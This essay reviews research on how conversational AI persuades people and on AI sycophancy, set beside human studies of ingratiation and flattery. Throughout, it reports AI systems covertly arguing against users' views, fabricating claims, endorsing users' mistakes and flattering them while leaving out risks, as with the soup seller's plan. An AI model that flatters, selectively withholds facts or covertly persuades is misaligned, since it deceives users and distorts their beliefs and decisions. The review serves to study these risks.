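*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured effects directly. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models. The experiments covered 707 political issues, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

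The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Generating at least 12 replies each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models only) | 2.32 |
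| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Personalising the model's replies | 0.43 |

Personalising replies added the least. The researchers tried three methods, one of which trained the model on data about people's politics and backgrounds, and none added more than a point.

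Well-known psychological techniques also did poorly when the study compared eight sets of instructions. One set told the model to use deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories. Another told it to recast the issue in terms of the participant's moral values. Both made models less persuasive than the basic instruction, which produced a shift of 8.34 points. The instruction to use facts did best, at 10.60 points. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that more manipulative cues did not reliably lead to more success.

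The number of checkable claims seems to explain much of the pattern. Each additional claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. The claims did not have to be true. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling one model to make up information led to more false claims without a significant gain in persuasion.

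Advanced models were not essential either, since the reply-selection method made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of the most advanced models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

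In a smaller study, Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared a single generic message with messages aimed at the individual and with interactive conversations. The more elaborate versions did little better than the generic message. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that the core facts and claims were identical in every group, and that attitudes moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

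Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. This may be because the conversations gave the model room to add facts. If so, planning over several turns may matter less than having more space.

### Why AI beats expert persuaders

Evidence that AI can out-persuade even highly skilled people suggests that persuasion doesn't depend mainly on rare talent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In text conversations about UK policies, AI shifted opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions.

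The difference came largely from how much the AI could write. The models averaged 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Even after practising against the AI and studying their earlier conversations, the debaters trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the gap disappeared, and the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

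The limit also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points. Ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7. This suggests that information mattered more than warmth, but the limit reduced both, so the result doesn't completely separate their effects.

The results from the human conversations were similar. In 71% of them, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

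Scarcity helps explain these results, since no human can write hundreds of relevant words in under a second. But the AI's advantage was speed, and the humans could match its persuasiveness once it lost that advantage. Flattery gains less from speed because a compliment is short.

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked whether participants would give money. After talking to an AI that explained what donations achieve, people gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more than the control group. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

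### Hidden and open persuasion

When people think of dangerous AI persuasion, they perhaps most readily imagine a long covert campaign. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one over two months in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 chatbot users to three groups. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

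Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert campaign took more planning and was harder to detect, but it had a much smaller effect.

This doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, whereas the open conversation was about persuasion from the start, so people in the open conversation may have heard more arguments.

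Other experiments have changed only what people know about the AI's aims. In *Just the Facts*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale among those participants, compared with 10.9 points among those who weren't warned. That difference could be due to chance, but the study could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 6 or 7 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion on UK policy issues. Hiding that intent may therefore help a persuader somewhat without being essential.

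People can also miss influence that relies on honest arguments. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, Anthropic gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task and an AI agent to help. For each choice of method, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agents had to argue without distorting the data and give way if the evidence went against them. The analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time on average, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 52% thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

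### What the results imply for flattery

Charm seems to change political and conspiracy beliefs less than information does. Costello and colleagues told one version of their AI to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning. That version relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and reduced belief by 3.8 points, about a third as much as the usual version. In a separate experiment, a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, reduced belief by 1.4 points. The comparison across experiments is rough, but it suggests that friendly talk without facts has a small effect at best. A single fact-based message, which left no time to build rapport, had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

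Most persuasive chatbots are also pleasant, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their charm from the effect of their arguments. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots' most common tactic was "being polite and providing evidence", and they were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. That result shows that the evidence mattered, but not how persuasive the chatbots would have been if they had kept the evidence and dropped the politeness.

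Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models encourage 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that combined every technique.

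The technique closest to praise in that study was "identity labeling", which encouraged participants to see themselves as people who act on their values. It raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so it did no worse than facts. It differs from flattery because it was always used to support a specific request.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The soup seller likewise already liked her plan and only had to act on it, so her case may have more in common with the petitions than with the experiments on political opinions. The stakes were different, though, because signing a petition takes a minute and she stood to lose $20,000.

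An assistant may not need a goal to shift opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested voice conversations in which participants rated their opinions from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). An AI that argued for "too far" shifted opinions by 0.38 relative to a control group. A non-directive AI shifted them by 0.37 in the other direction.

How often people encounter each kind of influence also matters. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. These objections are weaker for flattery, because people voluntarily bring their plans to an assistant and the praise comes as part of the answer. If the praise led to bad private decisions,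 the results would be scattered across many households and would not show up in an election.

None of these experiments isolates flattery. In most of them the model had a position to defend, often against the participant's own view, so it could not simply agree. A direct test would have the same model give two groups the same facts but add unearned praise for only one group.

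## How ingratiation works between people

Social psychologists have run experiments on flattery between people since the 1960s. Typically, all participants have the same encounter, except that one group also receives praise or agreement. Praise and agreement usually make people like whoever offers them, and have smaller effects on decisions such as whom to promote. But few of the studies measured whether flattery changes what people believe about anything other than the flatterer.

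### Jones's theory

Edward Jones regarded ingratiation as illicit, presumably because the ingratiator seems to be having an ordinary conversation while pursuing a goal the other person hasn't agreed to.

Jones described three main tactics. Other-enhancement means praising the other person, and it works because it is hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of you. Jones thought compliments worked best when they addressed something people doubted about themselves. Opinion conformity works because people tend to like those who share their views. He expected people to appreciate agreement most when they wanted something to be true but weren't sure it was. Self-presentation means describing yourself or behaving in ways the other person will find attractive, such as being modest about an achievement.

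The soup seller could easily meet both of Jones's conditions. She may doubt that she has a gift for business, and she hopes, but doesn't know, that offices want soup by subscription.

People ingratiate themselves either to gain something, which Jones called acquisitive ingratiation, or to avoid trouble, which he called protective. An employee who praises a manager's bad plan may want a promotion or just want to avoid an argument.

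The ingratiator's dilemma is that the more a person has to gain from being liked, the more reason he has to flatter, but the more suspicious his praise looks. The soup seller has little reason to doubt a stranger on a train who calls her plan brilliant, but good reason to doubt a broker who says the same and earns a commission on her investment. *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of company directors by Westphal and Shani, describes the dilemma in terms of status: the people most worth winning over tend to be the hardest to win over by ingratiation.

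Vonk's encyclopedia entry, *Ingratiation*, explains that onlookers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while its target often doesn't. Jones argued that neither the flatterer nor the target has much reason to look closely at the flattery, because the flatterer gets what he wants and the target enjoys the praise.

### Where a change of belief would come in

The usual explanation for why ingratiation works is that praise or agreement makes the target like the ingratiator, which makes the target more willing to do him favours and judge him kindly.

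In *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, Wayne and Liden (1995) tested whether employees' efforts to make a good impression lead to higher performance ratings because supervisors come to like them more and see them as more similar to themselves. The researchers measured these efforts, liking and perceived similarity six weeks after each employee and supervisor began working together, and collected performance ratings after six months. The results supported the overall model.

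Praise can also lead directly to small favours. In a restaurant experiment by John Seiter, two waitresses in Utah served 94 pairs of diners and complimented some of them on their choice of dish. Those diners tipped an average of 18.9% of the bill, compared with 16.4% for the others, a difference of about a dollar on a $40 bill.

Liking someone doesn't improve every judgement of them, though. At Princeton, Debra Godfrey and colleagues had 50 pairs of students, all strangers to their partners, talk for 20 minutes and again a week later. Before the second conversation, they told one student in some of the pairs to make the other like them. The partners' ratings of these students' likeability rose from 6.55 to 7.35 out of 10, but their ratings of the students' competence barely changed, from 5.85 to 5.80.

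In most of these studies, the person who receives the praise judges the person who gives it. But the soup seller has to judge a business plan, and flattery could affect that judgement in two ways. She might like the flatterer, trust him more, and therefore believe what he says about the plan. Or she might take the word "brilliant" as evidence that the plan is good, whether or not she likes him. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people how likely their plans were to succeed, with and without the flattery. Ingratiation researchers have seldom asked such questions.

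Some evidence suggests that flattery increases trust. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) cites an earlier paper by Vonk for the finding that people see flatterers as more credible. However, people may trust a flatterer more without changing their minds about a particular plan.

### How large the effects are

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly larger one on liking. The blog post *Political Skills which Increase Income* gives the number of studies as 69 and lists the effect of each tactic as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

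If ratings follow a bell curve, the d of 0.31 for flattery means that about 62% of people who are flattered will rate the flatterer above the average rating from people who aren't. With no effect, the share would be 50%. The table converts the other figures in the same way.

| Tactic | Cohen's d | Share whose rating is above the comparison group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 | 62% |
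| Opinion conformity | 0.23 | 59% |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 | 56% |
| Several tactics, or the ingratiator's own choice | 0.10 | 54% |
| Doing favours | 0.05 | 52% |

The figure for self-presentation combines tactics with very different results. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and self-promotion had −0.17, so people who promoted themselves did slightly worse than if they hadn't. Flattery and agreement take little effort, yet both had larger effects than doing favours.

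Gordon found that the effects also depended on how transparent the ingratiation was and on the status of the two people. According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, flattery was the most effective tactic whoever the target was, and by far the most effective with superiors. Among equals, agreement was nearly as effective. Ingratiation worked less well when targets recognised it, but it generally still had some effect.

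The same post reports that Gordon's effects were much larger in laboratories than in real workplaces, where the average was negative. Transparency may explain the difference, since a reply to the post points out that in Gordon's tables, the setting no longer significantly predicted the effect once he accounted for transparency. A close colleague may notice a sudden change in someone's manner sooner than a stranger in a laboratory would.

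A later review was more favourable to ingratiation at work. Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) combined 23 studies of how influence tactics relate to career success. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Ingratiation had a correlation of 0.23 with career success, slightly below rational argument at 0.26. The correlations for assertiveness, self-promotion and offers of exchange were close to zero.

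Facts did much better than charm in the experiments on political opinions, but rational argument and ingratiation came close here. This is probably because a supervisor deciding on a promotion is judging a person, so how pleasant someone is to work with is relevant, as it is not to whether a carbon tax is a good idea or whether customers will cancel their soup.

Peck and Levashina (2017) report that Higgins and colleagues also found a stronger relationship in the laboratory (0.33) than in the field (0.21). Peck and Levashina's own review, *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, covers 18 articles and 8,635 people. It groups flattery and agreement with other tactics that focus on the other person, including favours and bargaining. After correction for measurement error, these tactics correlated at 0.17 with interview ratings and 0.25 with job performance ratings.

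Unlike Higgins and colleagues, Peck and Levashina found that these tactics had a slightly stronger relationship with ratings in real interviews (0.20) than in mock ones (0.15). They had only 12 results for interviews and 4 for job performance, so small differences may not mean much. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation (0.25 squared). Some of that may not be an effect of ingratiation, because employees who are doing well may get on better with their managers and have more nice things to say to them.

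### When the motive shows

Flattery can work even on people who recognise it as insincere. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) had participants read an advertisement in which a clothes shop complimented them on their sense of style. Participants could tell that the shop wanted their custom, and they allowed for this in their considered opinions of it. But their immediate reactions remained favourable, and these influenced their later responses more than their considered opinions did. Rogers and colleagues cite these experiments for their conclusion that flattery works "even when it is insincere". If so, asking people whether they believed a compliment could understate its effect on them.

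People are also more easily swayed by praise for themselves than by praise for others. In a typical experiment, some participants talk to a flatterer while others watch the same flatterer praise someone else. This comparison dates back at least to *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968). Vonk (2002) found that targets judged the flatterer more favourably than onlookers did, and that onlookers were more likely to suspect selfish motives. Rogers and colleagues explain that people want to believe good things about themselves. Most already think fairly well of themselves, so a compliment sounds plausible and they don't examine it.

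Job interviews show a similar gap. Peck and Levashina found that candidates' attempts to make a good impression were more strongly related to their ratings when the ratings came from the person they were trying to impress than when they came from an observer. Raters who read someone else's conversation with an AI are also observers, so they will probably underestimate the effect of its flattery.

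Ingratiation can backfire if the motive becomes too obvious. Darren Treadway and colleagues found that it helped employees only when their supervisors didn't detect the motive. In a study by William Turnley and Mark Bolino, 171 students rated their teammates from a class project. Students who were good at adapting their behaviour to an audience seemed more likeable when they tried to ingratiate themselves. Those who were bad at it were more likely to come across as sycophants. Hartman, who also studied student teams, found that people liked an ingratiating teammate more if they thought the motive was sincere.

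Skill therefore does matter when people flatter each other, but much of it goes into hiding what they want. Anyone can think of a compliment, but it is difficult to give one to your boss in the week before promotions without arousing suspicion.

### Agreement for money

In *Ingratiation: Experimental Evidence*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014) tested whether people would change their stated opinions for a reward, and whether doing so would earn them the reward. They first asked 500 students in Lyon to rate a painting, a piece of reggae music, a carbon tax and a proposal to give legal status to illegal immigrants, each from 1 to 100.

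The students then played in groups of four. Three of them answered quiz questions, and the fourth, the judge, gave 10 points to one of them and 5 to each of the other two. Eighteen points were worth one euro. Before choosing, the judge could look up the players' quiz scores and their opinions on one of the topics. The judge earned 12 points regardless of the choice, and so lost no points by rewarding a player for agreeing.

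In one version of the game, players learned the judge's opinion and could privately change their own before the judge saw it. When the two opinions differed, players moved theirs closer to the judge's 57% of the time. Some may have done this because they were unsure of their views or liked to conform. The researchers therefore ran another version in which a lottery decided who got the 10 points, so agreeing brought no advantage. Players still moved closer 32% of the time. The difference of 25 percentage points roughly measures how often people agreed in order to win.

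Robin and colleagues also measured how far players moved. A player who started 40 points away from the judge and ended 10 points away had closed 75% of the gap. Players who did not move further away closed 42% of the gap on average when the judge chose the winner, and 19% when the lottery did.

Agreeing with the judge raised a player's chance of winning, though by less when judges had reason to suspect the agreement. In a version where nobody could change their opinion, having the opinion closest to the judge's, rather than the second closest of the three, raised a player's chance by 22.5 percentage points. When judges knew that players could change their opinions, the advantage fell to 9.7 points, which is still noticeable given that a judge picking at random would give each player a one-in-three chance. Having the best quiz score raised the chance of winning by more, 32 points in the first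 case and 35 in the second.

The averages hide big differences between judges. Of the 71 judges for whom the researchers could estimate what influenced them, 21 responded only to quiz scores, 11 only to opinions, 24 to both and 15 to neither. About half of these judges therefore rewarded players for agreeing with them.

Small changes to the incentives affected both players and judges. When players lost one point for changing an opinion, the share who moved neither closer nor further away rose from 37% to 64%. When the judge's pay depended on the group's quiz scores, judges gave more weight to ability but still rewarded agreement.

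Like most of this research, the study did not measure whether beliefs changed. Judges gave their opinions only once, at the start. A judge who saw that other players shared his view of the carbon tax may have become more certain of it, but the researchers recorded only whom he rewarded.

### Mimicry

People also win others over by copying them, often without meaning to. *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from OpenTextBC's open psychology textbook, treats imitation as a subtle kind of conformity and adds that people's emotional states become more like those of the people they spend time with.

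In the best-known experiment, by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh (1999), participants discussed photographs with a stranger who was secretly working for the researchers. The stranger copied some participants' posture and mannerisms and behaved neutrally with the others. The copied participants liked the stranger more, giving an average rating of about 6.6 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.9 from the others. Rick van Baaren and colleagues later found that a waitress in the Netherlands received larger tips when she repeated customers' orders back to them word for word.

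Other results have been less consistent. Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton (2016) had people talk to virtual-reality characters, some of which copied their head and body movements. In their first study, with 50 participants, people felt more rapport with the characters that copied them. In the second, with 40 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance, the researchers found no effect on rapport or trust.

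This research is only loosely relevant to emotional mirroring by an AI assistant. A text assistant can't copy someone's posture. The waitress's repetition is closer to what an assistant does, but ordering dinner is very different from sharing excitement about a risky investment. The experiments measured liking, rapport, trust and tips, not whether people made worse decisions.

### Flattering people with power

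Research on company boards suggests that well-disguised flattery works on powerful people, even though the ingratiator's dilemma ought to protect them because they expect it. According to Robin and colleagues, Westphal and Stern (2006) used survey data from Forbes 500 companies to show that managers seeking board seats used personal influence as a substitute for elite credentials. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) describes a later study by the same researchers, which found that corporate leaders were more likely to win board seats at other companies if they used subtle but sophisticated flattery and agreement. For example, asking a colleague how he made such a difficult strategy succeed disguises a compliment as a request for advice.

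Before meeting someone they wanted to win over, the directors in *Psyched-up to Suck-up* thought about that person in ways that made them like him or her more. Fradera (2016), writing for the British Psychological Society, explains that this made their flattery more convincing. They may have partly meant the compliment by the time they gave it.

Doing favours for flatterers can damage a leader's reputation. Rogers and colleagues ran 13 studies, totalling 4,612 participants, on how observers see leaders who do this. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. When they did, they tended to think the leader less competent and the organisation less fair, and felt less committed to the leader. The effect on how warm the leader seemed was mixed, because granting a favour can also look generous, especially when observers don't know the leader well.

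These results don't show that the leaders were fooled, since a manager might know what a flatterer wants and grant the favour anyway, and observers could still think the manager naive. But they suggest that colleagues act as a check, because they notice flattery that the leader may miss and think less of a leader who rewards it. A private conversation with an AI assistant lacks this check because nobody else is watching. That was true when the assistant praised the soup seller's plan, and it would be true if a finance minister tried out a budget on it.

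### Applying this to a threshold

Flattery would probably show up in a survey of how much users like an assistant, but such a survey would be a poor basis for a persuasion threshold. The Princeton students became more likeable without seeming any more competent, so liking can rise while other judgements stay the same. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to changes in beliefs and behaviour, so evaluators would have to measure those directly.

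The effects on hiring and job ratings are modest, so flattery of this strength probably wouldn't cause a "substantial" change in the average person. But some people may be much more susceptible. About half of the judges in Lyon didn't reward agreement at all, so the effect on the rest must have been larger than the average.

It is harder to say how the ingratiator's dilemma applies to a machine. The assistant has no promotion or commission to gain by flattering the soup seller, so she may not suspect its praise as she would a broker's. In that case, even clumsy flattery could work, since the assistant would need little of the skill people use to hide their motives. But she may also learn that it praises everyone and discount its praise, as the judges discounted agreement they knew players could fake.

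## Whether people recognise and discount flattery from a machine

Flattery that people recognise and ignore is unlikely to persuade them, so there is little reason to count it towards a persuasion threshold. If they don't recognise and ignore it, even clumsy flattery could matter, and the EU's Code of Practice gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Experiments suggest that people often notice heavy compliments from an assistant and sometimes trust it less because of them. They are worse at noticing agreement, and those who do notice don't always discount it.

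### Two opposite predictions

People might fail to discount flattery from a machine because, unlike a broker on commission, it has no visible motive. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* that flattery usually makes people sceptical when it comes from a person, but may not when it comes from an assistant.

The opposite prediction is that a machine's praise is worthless. A compliment from an experienced caterer would please the soup seller because the caterer can tell good plans from bad ones. If she thinks the assistant has no judgement of its own, she learns nothing when it calls her plan "brilliant".

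Chai, Li and Huang (2026), in *Machine talk*, ran five studies on how shoppers respond to service robots and human staff. Shoppers were more receptive to flattery from robots but preferred genuine praise from people. They thought that human flatterers were self-interested and that people who gave genuine praise meant well. They saw no motive in the robot either way, which helped its flattery and hurt its praise.

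Making the robot look more human did not change this, but drawing attention to its thought processes made shoppers more likely to see a motive. Many AI assistants now show some of their reasoning, which might make users more suspicious of the assistants' compliments. However, a shop robot is a very different product.

### Praise that people knew was empty

Research on flattery from computers goes back at least to *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997). In that study, 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave each person one of three kinds of feedback: praise they had been told was sincere, praise they knew had nothing to do with how well they were doing, or generic feedback without praise.

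The people who knew their praise was empty still felt better than those who received generic feedback. They also thought they had performed better, and they rated the computer and the interaction more highly. They responded much as people who believed the praise was sincere did.

The participants' higher opinion of their own performance is the most important result here, because it is a belief about something other than the flatterer. Studies of flattery between people have rarely measured such beliefs. But the experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere and empty praise. People in 1997 were also less used to computers that praised them than people are now.

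Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers can have the same general effects as flattery from people. This fits a broader theory that people apply social habits to computers without thinking. The theory has critics. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz use an experiment with typed conversations to argue that people treat computers and people differently.

### When agreement becomes suspicious

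*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) provides early evidence that sycophancy can reduce trust in a modern chatbot. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave an initial answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version designed to agree with them. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question, but could ignore it on the other two.

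In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group. Trust ratings rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic one.

Finding out that the chatbot was wrong was probably not the only reason people lost trust in it. To check whether this alone explained the loss, Carro told half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among people in the sycophantic group who were not told, 16 followed the chatbot throughout, or about 64% if the group was split evenly. That is still well below the standard group's 94%.

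Of those 16 people, 15 said that the chatbot's answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. They could still follow it despite their distrust, and did, because following a chatbot that agrees with you just means keeping your own answer.

Carro acknowledged that the agreement was highly exaggerated, which made it hard to say whether people objected to the chatbot's tone or to what it said.

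### Compliments and agreement tested separately

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested agreement and warmth separately. In the study, 224 Americans each discussed driverless cars with one of four assistants, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and given the same information. Every assistant began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two then took the person's side, while the other two kept giving pros and cons. One assistant in each pair was warm and full of praise, and the other had a neutral, professional tone.

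Afterwards, participants rated whether the assistant had seemed artificial, insincere or pretending to please. The researchers reversed these ratings to give an authenticity score from 1 to 7. They also measured opinions about driverless cars before and after the conversation.

| Assistant | Authenticity | People whose initial view held or strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments, takes the user's side | 3.55 | 67.9% |
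| Compliments, stays balanced | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral tone, takes the user's side | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral tone, stays balanced | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreeing with the user made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic but the neutral one more authentic. Lower perceived authenticity went with lower trust. In written comments, 26 people who had used the assistant that both praised and agreed with them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose neutral assistant had agreed with him thought it did so because "I was making good points".

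Compliments did not harm trust in every way. They gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which went with higher trust. Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. But compliments and agreement together seemed fake.

The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the gaps in authenticity were less than half a point and each average had a standard error of about 0.2. Participants also saw little difference in tone between the assistants, rating the complimentary ones 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. A stronger contrast might have produced a larger effect.

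Opinions about driverless cars did not change significantly overall. The share of people whose initial view held or strengthened was highest with the neutral assistant that agreed with them, but this result was exploratory and included people whose views didn't change.

In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says people can often recognise excessive flattery, but quiet changes of opinion are "much harder to detect". The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how authentic the assistants seemed, not whether people noticed when they changed position.

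### Agreement is the hardest to notice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested detection more directly in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They built two chatbots on the same model, one that endorsed users' mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. They kept the chatbots otherwise similar and did not add flattery. Twenty-four students who were new to machine learning used both chatbots to fix faulty programs.

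When interviewers asked what differences they had noticed, only 7 students mentioned anything related to agreement. Another 5 mentioned things like formatting or the depth of explanations, and 12 had noticed no difference. The students rated the chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, although they did worse with the one that agreed with them. Some thought their own questions were to blame. Students who frequently used chatbots were no better at spotting the agreement. In other experiments, users have rated sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

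The students were beginners, and one pointed out that wrong answers are easier to spot in a field you know well. But people often ask for advice about a field because they don't know it well. The soup seller, for example, needs the assistant to tell her how often office customers cancel because she doesn't know.

People notice a chatbot's agreement more easily when they read someone else's conversation than when they are in the conversation themselves. In two studies for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 586 people read a stranger's conversation with a chatbot and rated it. In the first study, readers gave chatbots that researchers had instructed to be sycophantic 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement, compared with 2.70 for chatbots told to challenge the user. For obsequiousness, which covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, the scores were 3.82 and 2.17. Readers therefore noticed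 agreement at least as clearly as flattery when a questionnaire asked about it.

But they didn't trust the chatbot less for agreeing uncritically. Obsequiousness correlated with trust at −0.26 in one study and −0.34 in the other, while uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with it. These are only correlations, and readers of a stranger's conversation may be harder to win over than the person in it.

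Together, these studies suggest that the crudest flattery is the easiest to notice and agreement the hardest, at least for the person receiving it. Compliments can even serve as a warning. Several students whom Bo and colleagues interviewed associated a cheerful, agreeable tone with unreliable answers, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude". If a developer trained an assistant to stop giving effusive compliments but left it just as likely to agree, users could lose that warning. For example, the soup seller might be suspicious of "You were born to do this" but not of "The demand assumptions look reasonable."

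An assistant can also please people by staying silent, as when the assistant failed to mention cancellations. Ryu and colleagues had 31 people discuss moral dilemmas with chatbots, one of which avoided disagreeing and told people that the choice was theirs. Most people found it insincere, but some took its silence as approval. Its refusal to take a side was easy to notice, though, and an assistant that discusses a business plan at length but leaves out one problem would be much harder to catch.

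### Noticing is not the same as discounting

Some users test their assistants for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users looked for words such as "Perfect" and "Fantastic", compared answers from different chatbots, and checked whether rephrasing a question changed the answer. Some pretended to be someone else. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup purposely gave it weak business ideas, and it supported all of them.

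People who discuss sycophancy online are probably more alert to it than most people. Noshin and colleagues also found that users coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers. Someone who wants reassurance may recognise flattery and still welcome it.

Even users who want the truth may not discount agreement enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites two men who developed false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect the chatbot was being sycophantic, but their beliefs continued to spiral.

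The researchers used a mathematical model to test whether a perfectly rational user would do better. The user starts unsure whether a claim is true. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. Sometimes the chatbot picks the evidence impartially, and sometimes it reports whatever best supports her opinion, making up evidence if necessary.

In the model, supporting evidence is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time it supports the claim. If she starts at even odds, she passes 99% certainty once she has heard 12 more supporting reports than opposing ones.

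Now suppose she knows that the chatbot automatically agrees with her in half its replies. It will then agree with her 80% of the time if the claim is true (50% from automatic agreement and 30% from impartial reports that happen to support her) and 70% of the time if the claim is false. Agreement should therefore multiply her odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. This is much weaker evidence than before, but it is still evidence, so a long run of agreement can mislead her.

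In practice, a user wouldn't know how sycophantic a chatbot was and would have to work it out from its replies. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who did this. Being aware of possible sycophancy made her less likely to become almost certain of something false, but did not remove the risk. The risk remained even when the chatbot could report only true facts, because it could still choose which ones to mention. Real people reason less carefully than the simulated user, so a warning label might help them even less.

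### Mirroring and warmth

Researchers have rarely tested emotional mirroring by chatbots separately from other kinds of friendliness. The closest measure in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is excitement, or how enthusiastic the chatbot seemed. Unlike obsequiousness, excitement correlated with higher trust (about 0.25 in both studies). It also correlated with higher ratings for empathy. But excitement isn't quite mirroring, since a chatbot that was cheerful with a grieving user would score highly for excitement without reflecting the user's mood.

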